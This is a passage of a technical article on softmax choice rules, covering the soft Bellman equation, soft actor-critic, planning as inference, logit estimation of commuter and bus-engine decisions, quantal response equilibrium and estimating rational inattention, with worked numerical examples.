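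- If the state is bad, the options are worth 0 and 1, and the choice is worth log(½ × 1 + ½ × 2.72) = 0.620.

Chance determines the state, so waiting is worth the ordinary average, 0.3 × 2.434 + 0.7 × 0.620 = 1.164. The decision maker compares this with 1 and waits with probability 0.541.

A strict maximiser would value waiting at 1.6 and always wait. The softer decision maker values it less because they will sometimes choose badly tomorrow, which lowers their average payoff to 1.340, and because tomorrow's deliberation penalty takes off another 0.176.

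The general version is the soft Bellman equation. Let r(s, a) be the immediate payoff of action a in decision state s, P(s′|s, a) the probability that s′ comes next, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), summed over next decision states

V(s) = (1/β) log Σ q(a|s) exp(βQ(s, a)), summed over actions.

The ordinary Bellman equation, from the 1950s, has the maximum of Q(s, a) in the second line. The person takes action a with probability q(a|s) exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

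Many writers leave out the base q. In a single choice, this changes the value but not the probabilities. In a sequence, it also changes earlier choices, because a menu with more options gets a larger bonus. For example, if waiting leads to ten identical, worthless options, then with the base, waiting is worth 0 and the decision maker waits with probability 0.269. Without the base, waiting is worth log 10, or 2.303, and the probability of waiting is 0.786.

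### Why the equation has one solution

If a problem has no last day, one cannot solve it by working backwards from the end. One can instead guess a value for every decision state, put the guesses into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeat with the results. Pitis gives the standard proof that this process converges to the solution when γ is below 1.

If two sets of guesses differ by at most d in any decision state, averaging over next decision states cannot increase the difference, and discounting reduces it to at most γd. The log-sum-exp cannot increase it either, because adding the same amount to every utility raises the value by exactly that amount, and raising only some of them adds less. So after each round, the largest difference is at most γ times what it was before. Two different solutions would stay the same distance apart, so there can be only one solution, and any starting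 guess converges to it. Grau-Moya and colleagues prove the same for their version, in which a second parameter tilts beliefs about how the world works.

For example, choosing every day among options worth 3, 1 and 0 with γ = 0.9 has a value of 2.071/0.1, or 20.71. The first three rounds of updating from a guess of 0 give 2.071, 3.935 and 5.612.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The equation entered economics through Rust (1987). *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* modelled how Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines. Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and repair records for 162 buses from 1974 to 1985. He replaced an engine after about five years and 200,000 miles on average, but the mileage at replacement ranged from about 82,000 to 387,000.

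In the model, Zurcher decides each month whether to keep or replace each engine. Keeping it incurs an operating cost that rises with mileage, including the cost of annoying passengers when a bus breaks down. Replacing it has a large immediate cost and resets the mileage to zero. Zurcher also knows things that the records omit, such as a driver's report or a lack of free service bays. Rust represents these as Gumbel noise in the payoff of each action. One month's noise can affect the next month's only through mileage, which Rust admits is a strong assumption.

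The replacement probability then follows the softmax rule, applied to current payoffs plus discounted future values. Before the noise is known, next month's choice is worth the log-sum-exp of its options' values, so the values satisfy the soft Bellman equation without a base. But Zurcher maximises exactly, with no deliberation penalty, and his choices look random only to someone who cannot see the noise terms. Omitting the base makes sense here because each extra option adds another chance of a favourable noise term.

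To estimate the costs, Rust wrote a program with two loops. The outer loop tries different cost parameters. For each set of parameters, the inner loop solves the equation for 90 ranges of mileage and calculates how probable Zurcher's actual decisions were. The estimates use 8,156 monthly observations on 104 buses.

Choices alone reveal costs only relative to the size of the noise. To convert the costs into dollars, Rust used the company's figure of $9,499 for replacing an engine in the newer buses, which makes one unit of utility worth about $810. Rust estimates that monthly operating costs rise by $3.75 for every 5,000 miles on the newer buses and by $1.70 on a group of older ones. This difference would explain why Zurcher replaced the newer engines about 57,600 miles earlier even though they cost about a quarter more to replace.

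Rust tested whether Zurcher looked ahead by comparing a model with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 to one with a factor of 0, in which he considers only the current month's costs. The forward-looking model fits better, with p-values of 0.029 for the newer buses and 0.053 for the older ones. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher myopic after all?*, corrected a discrepancy in how the original study processed the data and got almost the same p-values.

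The test result depends on assuming that costs rise linearly with mileage. With a cubic cost function, the forward-looking model's log-likelihood advantage on the newer buses shrinks from about 2.4 to 0.1, and Rust notes that the data cannot identify the discount factor if the cost function can take any form. Better evidence for foresight is that the short-sighted model implies an implausibly steep rise in operating costs, about $126 a month for every 5,000 miles. Rust also showed Zurcher several curves of replacement probability against mileage. Zurcher picked those that level off at 7 or 8 per cent a month, as the forward-looking model predicts, whereas the short-sighted model's curve exceeds 20 per cent at high mileage.

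### Rewarding entropy in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to act, derived the same equation in a different way. The program maximises its total expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy of its action probabilities in each decision state it visits. Brian Ziebart developed this objective in his 2010 thesis on "maximum causal entropy", largely to infer people's goals from their behaviour. "Causal" means that each action may depend on what has happened so far but not on future chance events.

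The best-known algorithm of this kind is soft actor-critic, which Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues published in 2018. It handles continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, where exp(βQ) can't be summed over all the options. One neural network, the critic, estimates Q, and another, the actor, outputs a distribution over actions. Training moves the actor towards the softmax of the critic's estimates and moves the critic towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next decision state.

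The algorithm can estimate that value from a single sampled action. Once the actor's probabilities π follow the softmax rule, Q(s, a) − (1/β) log π(a|s) equals V(s) for every action a, by the same rearrangement that proved the variational identity. Until then, the average of this quantity over the actor's actions is below V(s). The algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, because errors in a single critic tend to inflate the estimated values of the chosen actions.

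Soft actor-critic is still widely used. *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) calls it one of the most popular algorithms of the decade, and *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026) uses it to steer a simulated underwater vehicle along a pipeline.

### Planning as inference, and the problem of luck

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives these methods from Bayes' rule. At each step, imagine a signal of success that appears with probability exp(βr), where r is the reward. For this to be a probability, rewards must not be positive, but subtracting a constant from all of them ensures that. Now suppose that the signal appeared at every step. A trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of decision states and actions, then has a posterior probability proportional to

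(its prior probability) × exp(β × its total reward).

The rule extends to sequences of decisions by applying exponential tilting to whole trajectories instead of single options. If each action has a deterministic outcome, the posterior probabilities of the actions are exactly those given by the soft Bellman equation. Planning becomes an inference problem, which researchers can solve with standard statistical algorithms.

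The method goes wrong when consequences are uncertain. Suppose a robot can take a long route, with a reward of −0.5, or a short cut. On the short cut, the reward is 0 with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.1 the robot crashes and the reward is −10. With β = 1, the probability of success is exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 on the long route and 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(−10) ≈ 0.900 on the short cut. Given success, the probability that the robot took the short cut is 0.900/(0.900 + 0.607) ≈ 0.597. But the soft Bellman equation uses the short cut's average reward, which is −1, and gives the short cut a probability of only 0.378.

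A worse crash makes almost no difference to the inference. If the reward for crashing were −1,000, the shortcut would still have a posterior probability of 0.597, whereas under the soft Bellman equation it would be almost zero.

The calculation correctly answers the question of what probably happened, given that things went well. If the robot took the short cut and succeeded, it almost certainly didn't crash, so the posterior cuts the probability of a crash from 0.1 to about 5 in a million. Conditioning on success has tilted the world's behaviour as well as the robot's, just as the tilted belief does for a single choice. The recursion for these values is

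Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (γ/β) log Σ P(s′|s, a) exp(βV(s′)),

for γ = 1, with a log-sum-exp over chance events where the soft Bellman equation has an average. A robot that planned this way would be relying on luck.

Levine's remedy is to approximate the posterior with a distribution that must use the true transition probabilities. Only the policy π, the rule that gives action probabilities in each decision state, is free to vary. We choose π to minimise the KL divergence of the resulting distribution over trajectories from the posterior. The true transition probabilities appear in both distributions and cancel, so the divergence equals a constant minus β times

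the expected sum, over steps, of r(s, a) − (1/β) log( π(a|s) / q(a|s) ).

Minimising the divergence therefore maximises expected reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy q, which leads back to the soft Bellman equation. Levine concedes that this solution is "a bit unsatisfying", because the restriction comes from outside the inference. The restriction is still right, because the robot can choose its route but not whether it crashes.

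*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) puts both approaches into one problem, with separate penalty rates for changing the policy and changing the transitions. The problem gives the soft Bellman equation when the transitions are fixed. Otherwise, the agent is optimistic or pessimistic, depending on the sign of the transition penalty rate. If the agent is optimistic, the two rates are equal and γ = 1, the equation is linear in exp(βV), so one can estimate the value by simulating the base policy many times and averaging exp(β × total reward). This convenience helps explain why the optimistic version has remained in use.

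Recent work treats the optimism as a known fault with several repairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it an artifact of exact inference. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describe an entropy correction that penalises plans for relying on lucky events. Approximate inference does not always remove the optimism, however. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) shows that a different approximation, which treats the transition probabilities and the state sequence as independent, again tilts the transitions towards valuable successor states.

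*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) instead uses a posterior over complete plans, each of which fixes one action for each decision state. It shows that this agrees with the entropy-regularised rule for a single choice but can differ when a decision state recurs. Suppose someone twice faces the same choice between options worth 1 and 0, with β = 1. Under the soft Bellman equation, they choose afresh each time and pick the better option with probability 0.731. If they draw one plan and follow it throughout, they compare totals of 2 and 0, and pick the better option both times with probability 0.881.

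Optimism can be useful when the agent doesn't know how the world works. In *Tractable Optimism*, Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues use it to make an agent explore, since it makes plans look more attractive when their results depend heavily on unknown facts. This makes sense for facts that the agent can learn by trying, but not for pure chance, since the short cut is just as dangerous however often the robot has taken it. They leave open how strong the optimism should be at each stage of learning and how to keep exploration safe.

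### What a low β costs and how to set it

Pitis compares the soft policy with the best possible one. If there are n actions in each decision state, the soft policy's expected return, meaning its discounted total reward without any entropy bonus, is at most

log n / (β(1 − γ))

below the maximum. For three actions with β = 1 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 10.99. If the actions are always worth 3, 1 and 0, the actual loss is only 3.54, so the bound can be very loose.

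Pitis also proves that the return never falls as β rises. Let β₁ be larger than β₂, and let J₁ and J₂ be the returns of the corresponding soft policies and H₁ and H₂ their total discounted entropies. Each policy is the best one for its own β, so

J₁ + H₁/β₁ ≥ J₂ + H₂/β₁ and J₂ + H₂/β₂ ≥ J₁ + H₁/β₂.

Adding the two inequalities shows that H₂ is at least H₁, and the first inequality then shows that J₁ is at least J₂. An agent that relies on luck has no such guarantee. In the one-period choice between the sure and risky options, when the state is tilted as well as the action, the average payoff falls from 0.95 at β = 0 to 0.929 at β = 1 and approaches 0.9 as β grows.

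This result assumes that the agent has already solved the equation. The entropy bonus is still useful while the agent is learning, because its estimates of Q contain errors and some randomness helps it discover them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the policy stays too random if 1/β is too large and becomes almost deterministic too soon if 1/β is too small.

At first, users of soft actor-critic set β by hand. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) explains that a fixed value causes trouble because the scale of the Q-values often changes a great deal as the policy improves. The usual solution is to choose a target entropy and let the algorithm adjust β until the policy meets it. For example, if the estimated values of three actions double from 3, 1 and 0 to 6, 2 and 0, the algorithm halves β, which keeps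 the action probabilities the same.

Someone still has to choose the target entropy. For the underwater vehicle, the target is −1.8, and a rule keeps 1/β from falling below 0.018. The target can be negative because the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026) lowers the target during training. Ilut and Valchev (2024), in *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, give a reason for lowering it in a model of human learning. They make the minimum entropy proportional to a person's remaining uncertainty about the value of their actions, so people experiment less as they learn.

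A low β can also leave the equation without a solution if some actions have a discount factor above 1, as an investment that multiplies future payoffs might. Pitis gives an example with one decision state and two actions. The safe action pays 10 and has a discount factor of 0.5. The risky one pays −25 and has a discount factor of 2. A strict maximiser always plays safe, which is worth 20, because taking the risk once would give −25 + 2 × 20, or 15. Without a base, the soft value V must satisfy

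exp(β(10 − V/2)) + exp(β(V − 25)) = 1.

The left-hand side is smallest when its second term is half its first, where it equals 1.89 exp(−5β/3). This exceeds 1 when β is below (1/5) log(27/4), about 0.382, so no finite value then solves the equation. The softmax rule always gives the risky action some probability, and at low β the doubling makes the value grow without limit. Above the threshold there are two solutions. At β = 1 they are 20.01 and 24.91, and repeated updating from a low guess reaches the smaller one.

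Pitis avoids the problem by assuming that the distant future eventually stops mattering under every policy, which excludes the example because someone who always took the risk would double the weight on the future at every step. The threshold also appears only when the rule omits the base. With a uniform base, the left-hand side must equal 2 instead of 1, and its minimum is below 2 for every positive β, so a solution always exists. The bonus for having two options makes the value grow without bound, because the risky action doubles that bonus at every step.

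### Inattention over time

An inattentive person who acts repeatedly can use today's information tomorrow. Jakub Steiner, Colin Stewart and Filip Matějka extended rational inattention to such problems in 2017. The choice rule keeps its form, with two changes. The payoff of each action now includes its future value, and the base is the probability of taking that action given the person's own past actions, averaged over states:

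P(a|ω, past actions) is proportional to P(a|past actions) exp(Q(a, ω)/λ).

Suppose there are two equally likely states and two actions. The action that matches the state pays 1, the other pays 0, and λ is 1. With a single period, the person is right with probability 0.731. If there is a second period, and the state changes between periods with probability 0.3, information gathered today is worth more, so the person learns more and is right today with probability 0.763. Tomorrow, before learning anything new, they assign probability 0.605 to their previous action still being right.

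They therefore start the second period biased towards repeating their first action, and they repeat it 72.8 per cent of the time. Their actions are more persistent than the state, which stays the same 70 per cent of the time. Even when the state now favours the other action, they repeat the first with probability 0.496, compared with 0.269 for someone without this bias.

If the state changes with probability 0.1, the person learns only in the first period. They choose correctly in that period with probability 0.858, and in the next they repeat their action without checking the state again.

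An economist who fitted a model like Rust's to these choices could mistake the inertia for a switching cost. With a 0.3 chance of change, past behaviour adds 0.984 to the log-odds of repeating an action, exactly as a switching cost of 0.984 would in a single softmax choice. The economist could tell the two apart by looking at choices when the state is more or less stable. A true switching cost would stay the same, but the inattentive person's bias shrinks as the state becomes less predictable and disappears when the old state doesn't help predict the new one.

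## How do economists fit the rule to markets and games?

Economists who fit a softmax rule to data can observe people's choices and the options' features, such as fares and travel times, but not utilities. They usually assume that utility is a weighted sum of the features and look for the weights that make the observed choices most probable, a method called logit estimation.

### Estimating a logit model

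Suppose three commuters choose between driving and taking the bus. Driving would save Ann and Bob 10 minutes each and Cat 20 minutes. Ann and Cat drive, and Bob takes the bus. If each minute saved adds w to the utility of driving and nothing else matters, someone who would save m minutes drives with probability

D(m) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θm)), where θ = βw.

The likelihood is the probability of all three choices together:

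L(θ) = D(10) × (1 − D(10)) × D(20).

At θ = 0 everyone is equally likely to drive or not, and the likelihood is 0.125. It rises to a peak of 0.178 at θ = 0.0756, then falls to 0.103 at θ = 0.2. The estimate is therefore 0.0756, which gives Ann and Bob each a 68 per cent chance of driving and Cat an 82 per cent chance.

With more people and options, the logarithm of the likelihood is

Σ [ βU(chosen option) − log Σ exp(βU(b)) ],

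where the outer sum runs over people and the inner one over each person's options. This function is concave in the weights, so a computer that climbs uphill cannot get stuck on a lower peak. At the top, the model's expected total of each feature, summed over the chosen options, matches the actual total. In the example, the two drivers save 30 minutes between them, and the fitted model also predicts 2 × 10 × 0.681 + 20 × 0.819, or 30.

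In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, Train (1977) fitted a model with 22 coefficients to the commuting choices of 771 workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. They could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. The geometric mean of the probabilities the fitted model gives to the workers' actual choices is 0.46, compared with 0.25 if all four options were equally likely.

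### Noisy choosers and people who don't much care

The commuters' choices determine θ but not β or w separately. For example, β could be 1 and a minute worth 0.0756, or β could be 0.1 and a minute worth ten times as much. People who care little about time but choose precisely behave exactly like people who care a lot but choose noisily, so more data of the same kind will not separate them.

Ratios of coefficients avoid the problem because β cancels. Train's coefficient for a minute of walking is −0.0689, and the coefficient for a cost equal to a minute's after-tax pay is −0.0284. The ratio is 2.43, so these workers would give up about 2.4 minutes' pay to avoid a minute's walk.

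Comparisons between groups are riskier. If older commuters' coefficients for time and fare are both half those of younger commuters, older commuters may care half as much about both, or they may choose more noisily. If only the coefficient for time is smaller, a difference in β alone cannot explain it. An outside measure of utility can also fix the scale, as the price of an engine did in Rust's study. In laboratory games, researchers usually assume that a player's utility is the money they win, which lets researchers estimate β directly.

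### Forecasting a railway before it opened

In the early 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden began testing logit on Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), an electric railway that commuters had never used. His team surveyed commuters' existing choices, forecast how many would use BART, and interviewed the same people again in 1975. Because of IIA, the team could add BART to the menu without re-estimating the model. They only had to calculate BART's utility from its fares, travel times and other features, using the coefficients for cars and buses.

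McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, gives these shares of journeys to work:

| | Forecast (%) | Actual (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Sharing a car | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| Bus | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The official forecast for BART was about 15 per cent. ACCESS Magazine (2016) reports that BART's own projection of total ridership was also too high, at 258,500 for 1975 when the actual figure was 131,400.

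McFadden concedes that the forecast was partly "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport. The version of the model in Train's results predicted that 12.3 per cent of workers would use BART, but only 6.8 per cent of the sample did. The excess came entirely from overestimating how many would walk to the station. The model predicted 7.5 per cent, but only four people in the sample (0.6 per cent) did so. It slightly underestimated how many would reach BART by car or bus.

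IIA was at most part of the reason the original model overpredicted public transport. The assumption is doubtful here because BART resembles a bus more than a car, and Train tested it with two models that put all public transport in one nest, one of them an early form of nested logit. These models still overpredicted public transport by 35 and 22 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the original.

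Two other causes seem more important. The model treated walking to BART as having the same unmeasured qualities as walking to a bus, but a model fitted after the opening showed that commuters liked walking to BART much less. The data also understated the length of walks to the bus, because planners had taken the figures from a simulation of a denser future network. McFadden's forecast for BART was far better than the official one, but a single accurate share is weak evidence for the softmax formula when a closely related model was off by a factor of almost two.

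### What a new option is worth

Planners also want to know whether a new service is worth building. If the noise in a logit model represents taste, the log-sum-exp gives an answer in money. A commuter whose back hurts today may really prefer the train, so each extra option adds another chance of a good match. NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* gives the formula for the average consumer surplus:

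surplus = (1/m) log Σ exp(V(a)) + a constant,

where V(a) is the estimated utility of option a and m is the estimated utility of one more dollar. Both estimates contain the same unknown factor β, which cancels.

Suppose the car has an estimated utility of 1, the bus has 0, and m is 0.5. Adding a train with a utility of 0.5 raises the log-sum from log(2.718 + 1) = 1.313 to log(2.718 + 1 + 1.649) = 1.680. Dividing the increase of 0.367 by m gives a benefit of $0.73 per journey. The train's share of journeys, 30.7 per cent, gives the same result, because the increase in the log-sum is −log(1 − 0.307).

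The figure matches the usual economic measure of benefit, the area under a demand curve. The area under the train's demand curve between its actual fare and a fare so high that nobody takes it is $0.73. When several fares change, the total does not depend on the order of the changes, because in a logit model the effect of one option's utility on another's probability is the same in both directions.

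The red bus problem also affects this formula. If the bus company painted half of its buses blue and the analyst counted them as a new option with a utility of 0, the log-sum would rise by 0.238, and the analyst would attribute a benefit of $0.48 per journey to the paint.

If the noise is error, adding the train makes commuters worse off on average. Suppose 1, 0.5 and 0 are the true utilities of the car, train and bus, and commuters sometimes fail to pick the best option. Their average utility then depends only on how often they choose each option, with no bonus for a good match. Before the train arrives, they drive with probability 0.731, so their average is 0.731. Afterwards, they drive with probability 0.506 and take the train with probability 0.307, and the average falls to 0.660. The train draws the same proportion of drivers and bus riders, but there are more drivers, and those who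 switch lose utility.

The table also includes the deliberation model from the opening section, with a uniform base over whatever is on the menu.

| What the noise represents | Value without the train | Value with the train | Change per journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | 1.313 | 1.680 | +$0.73 |
| Deliberation cost | 0.620 | 0.582 | −$0.08 |
| Error | 0.731 | 0.660 | −$0.14 |

All three rows have identical choice probabilities, so a good fit to the data does not show that the train is worth having. Repeated choices by the same person can help distinguish tastes from errors, because someone with stable tastes makes the same choice each time, while someone who makes random errors does not. But tastes that vary from day to day look just like errors, and an analyst who reports the usual log-sum benefit is assuming that the variation comes from tastes.

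### Games between noisy players

In a game, the utility of an action depends on what the other players do. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey adapted the softmax rule to games in 1995, with a concept they called quantal response equilibrium. In the logit version, each player chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βU(a)), where U(a) is the action's expected payoff given the other players' actual choice probabilities. Players make errors, but they correctly anticipate how often the others make them. Every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium.

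In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, nobody could gain by changing their strategy. A matching pennies game from Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt's 2001 collection of experiments shows the difference. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and at the same time Column chooses Left or Right. The table lists their payoffs in cents, with Row's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

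Let p be the probability of Top and q the probability of Left. Top pays Row 320q − 40 more than Bottom on average, and Left pays Column 40 − 80p more than Right. Both differences are zero in the only Nash equilibrium, so p is 1/2 and q is 1/8. The large prize changes Column's equilibrium behaviour but not Row's. Row would still choose Top half the time if the prize were 80, which would make the game symmetric.

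The logit equilibrium solves

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(320q − 40))) and q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(40 − 80p))).

With β = 0.06, the solution is p = 0.795 and q = 0.195. Top then pays Row 22.5 cents more than Bottom, and that difference makes Row choose Top 79.5 per cent of the time. Column responds by mostly playing Right, but not often enough to remove Top's advantage.

Goeree and Holt also ran the symmetric game and a version with a prize of 44. A β of about 0.06 fits the three games best overall, with 25 people in each role.

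| Prize (cents) | Choice | Nash (%) | Logit, β = 0.06 (%) | Observed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | Top | 50 | 79 | 96 |
| 320 | Left | 12.5 | 20 | 16 |
| 80 | Top | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| 80 | Left | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| 44 | Top | 50 | 35 | 8 |
| 44 | Left | 91 | 67 | 80 |

Nash equilibrium predicts Row's choices badly, because Row clearly responds to the prize. The logit equilibrium gets the direction of that response right but not its size. Adjusting β does not help, because no value raises the probability of Top above 85 per cent in the first game or lowers it below 34 per cent in the last. Nash equilibrium predicts Column's choices about as well as the logit equilibrium does.

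Given how the other players actually played, the better action in the two asymmetric games was worth between 5 and 37 cents more than the alternative, and between 80 and 96 per cent of people chose it. With β = 0.06, these proportions should have risen from 57 per cent at the smallest difference to 90 per cent at the largest, but the observed proportions show no such rise. The exponential curve may have the wrong shape, or people who play a game only once may not anticipate each other as accurately as the theory requires.

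### When another player knows the state

In some games, one player can learn something useful from the actions of another who already knows it. Suppose an insider knows whether the state is good in the running example, and a follower knows only that its probability is 0.3. The insider chooses between the sure option, worth 1, and the risky one, worth 3 or 0. The follower sees this choice and then makes their own. Both players have β = 1.

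The insider takes the risk with probability 0.881 in the good state and 0.269 in the bad one. If the follower sees the insider take the risk, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the good state to

0.3 × 0.881 / (0.3 × 0.881 + 0.7 × 0.269) = 0.584.

If the insider plays safe, the probability falls to 0.065. These are revealed posteriors, so they average back to 0.3. The follower takes the risk with probability 0.680 after seeing the insider take it, 0.309 after seeing the insider play safe, and 0.475 after seeing nothing.

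So far the insider has no reason to care what the follower believes. Now suppose the insider earns a commission of 1 whenever the follower takes the risk. The insider then gets an extra benefit from taking the risk, because doing so encourages the follower. The follower knows this and treats the insider's action as weaker evidence, which reduces the benefit. In equilibrium, the beliefs and the choice probabilities must be consistent with each other.

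| | No commission | Commission of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Insider takes the risk in the good state | 0.881 | 0.912 |
| Insider takes the risk in the bad state | 0.269 | 0.342 |
| Follower's belief in the good state after a risky choice | 0.584 | 0.534 |
| Follower's belief in the good state after a safe choice | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Follower takes the risk after a risky choice | 0.680 | 0.646 |

The commission makes a risky choice less convincing and a safe one slightly more convincing. The follower must know β as well as the payoffs, because the same action is stronger evidence when it comes from a more precise insider. Without the commission, an insider who never made errors would reveal the state completely.

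McKelvey and Palfrey extended their theory to games with successive moves in 1998. In a Nash equilibrium, some actions may have zero probability, and Bayes' rule does not determine the follower's belief after one of them. The logit version avoids this problem because every action has a positive probability.

### Can quantal response fit anything?

The logit formula comes from a particular distribution of noise. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok showed in 2008 that if the noise can have other distributions, a quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any choice frequencies in a single game, so a good fit in that case is no evidence for the theory.

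Suppose players in the game with a prize of 320 had chosen Top 10 per cent of the time and Left 50 per cent. Top would have paid Row 120 cents more on average than Bottom, but noise in Row's payoff from Bottom could explain why Row rarely chose Top. If that noise is +130 cents with probability 0.9 and −1,170 cents with probability 0.1, it averages zero but makes Bottom look better 90 per cent of the time. For Column, Left would have paid 32 cents more on average than Right, and noise on Right of +40 or −40 cents with equal probability would explain the even split. With this noise, both players respond correctly to each other's actual behaviour, as the equilibrium requires.

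The example has noise on only one of each player's actions. If the noise terms were independent and had the same distribution for every action, the better action would always be more likely. Neither condition alone is enough to rule out perverse choices.

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey had already proposed a remedy in 2005, in response to an earlier version of the objection. Their regular quantal response equilibrium imposes conditions directly on behaviour. A player must choose better actions more often than worse ones, and must choose an action more often if its payoff rises. Choice probabilities must also be positive and vary smoothly with payoffs.

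These conditions restrict the data even when the noise is unspecified. In the game with a prize of 320, suppose Row chose Top less than half the time. Left would then be better for Column, who would choose it more than half the time. But that would make Top better for Row, who would then choose it more than half the time, contradicting the assumption. Similar reasoning shows that the probability of Top must be above 1/2 and that of Left between 1/8 and 1/2. Less than a fifth of possible probability pairs meet these conditions, including the observed pair, 0.96 and 0.16. With a prize of 44, the probability of Top must be below 1/2 and that of Left between 1/2 and 10/11, and the observed probabilities again meet the conditions.

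Researchers can also hold the noise distribution fixed across games. The β that best fits the first game alone is about 0.04. When the prize is 44, this value predicts that Row will choose Top 37 per cent of the time and Column will choose Left 60 per cent of the time. The actual figures were 8 and 80 per cent. The theory is therefore testable, and the logit version with a single β fails here, although the weaker regular version is still consistent with the data.

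### Estimating the cost of information

Rational inattention raises the confounding problem in a new form, because its choice rule depends on λ and on the person's overall choice probabilities, which depend on a prior that the analyst may not know. Interest in such models is growing in both marketing and economics. Goethe University Frankfurt's *New article in Quantitative Marketing and Economics* describes work by Sergey Turlo and colleagues that uses rational inattention to explain why shoppers overlook some product attributes. Two papers from November 2026 examine what choice data can reveal about rationally inattentive people.

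*Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) splits each option's payoff into a part the person already knows, such as price, and a part they must learn about, such as quality. The analyst sees features that affect both parts. In the simplest case, everyone with the same observed features has the same payoffs and information cost. If the known part is fixed, λ equals the change in an option's payoff advantage divided by the change in its log-odds.

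In the running example, the risky option's advantage over the sure one is 2 in the good state and −1 in the bad. The inattentive person's log-odds of taking the risk are 1.446 in the good state and −1.554 in the bad. The advantage and the log-odds each differ by 3 between the states, so λ is 1. The overall choice probabilities cancel out, so the analyst can calculate λ without knowing the person's prior, and even if that prior is wrong.

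The analyst can then recover the prior from the same data. The odds of taking the risk in the good state are 4.25. Multiplying by exp(−2) removes the effect of the payoff advantage and leaves 0.575, the overall odds that the person planned for, or a probability of 0.365. The choice probabilities in the two states, 0.809 and 0.175, average to 0.365 only if the good state has a prior weight of 0.3. If the good state actually occurred half the time, the person would take the risk 49.2 per cent of the time, but the analyst would still recover the mistaken prior of 0.3.

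This calculation takes the payoffs as given. When they are unknown, Kristensen and Zhu prove that choices among three or more options can identify λ and how features affect the uncertain part of the payoff, once the analyst fixes the units by setting one feature's effect to 1 at a reference point. Identifying the known part is harder because it requires either knowledge of the prior or strong assumptions about the form of utility, such as knowing part of the function in advance.

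People with the same observed features may also differ in ways the analyst cannot see. The data still identify the uncertain part of the payoff, but the results for information costs need further assumptions. The paper has no general result for the known part of the payoff when the prior is unknown, although its method still works if the prior is close enough to the truth. Throughout, the analyst must know which features people already know, which they must learn about, and which affect the cost of learning.

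Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, considers a case where the analyst never observes what people are learning about. A worker sees the pay for an online task but must think about how well it suits them. The analyst sees only the share of workers who accept at each level of pay. To identify the effect of pay, the cost of information and the distribution of suitability, Wang makes four main assumptions:

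- Suitability is independent of pay and of whatever makes information easier or harder to acquire.
- Workers know the true distribution of suitability before they learn anything.
- The variance of suitability is 1, which fixes the units of utility.
- Some tasks have information costs that are zero or arbitrarily close to it.

Suppose a task is worth z + Ω, where z is known and Ω is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and refusing is worth 0. If information is free, half of workers accept whenever z is between −1 and 1. If information is costly, with λ = 1, nobody accepts when z is below −0.434 and everybody accepts when it is above 0.434, because outside this range learning Ω is not worth the cost. Costly information therefore narrows the range of pay over which workers go from all refusing to all accepting.

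Wang treats the curve of acceptance against pay as the distribution of a threshold, similar to a reservation wage. In the example, the variance of the threshold falls from 1 when information is free to 0.074 when λ = 1. In general, if V is this variance and δ is the effect of pay on utility, then

λ = (1 − δ²V) / (2δC),

where C is the covariance between the threshold and the log-odds of acceptance at that threshold. Here δ is 1 and C is 0.463, which gives λ = 1. When information is free, V equals 1/δ², so tasks with almost no information cost reveal δ. This is why the last assumption matters. Without it, a narrow range of thresholds could mean either that information is costly or that pay matters a great deal. Kristensen and Zhu do not need nearly free information, but they do need to observe features that people have yet to learn about.

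Wang applies the method to 137 job postings on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. The estimated information cost is 0.0033 for postings that specify both the task and the amount of work, and 0.0164 for those that specify only the task. The model predicts that if the information cost were zero, the average acceptance rate would rise from 2.6 to 12.9 per cent, and doubling the pay would raise acceptance by only 2.6 per cent of its level, instead of 22 per cent.

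The data are too weak to support these figures. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the lowest information cost runs from 0 to 8, and the interval for the effect of free information on acceptance runs from a fall of 4.4 percentage points to a rise of 14.9. Wang also had to assume how many workers saw each posting, because the data record only how many assignments remained. When Wang replaced the flexible distribution of suitability with a standard parametric family, the estimated information cost fell to zero for every kind of posting.

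## How well do these rules describe what people do?

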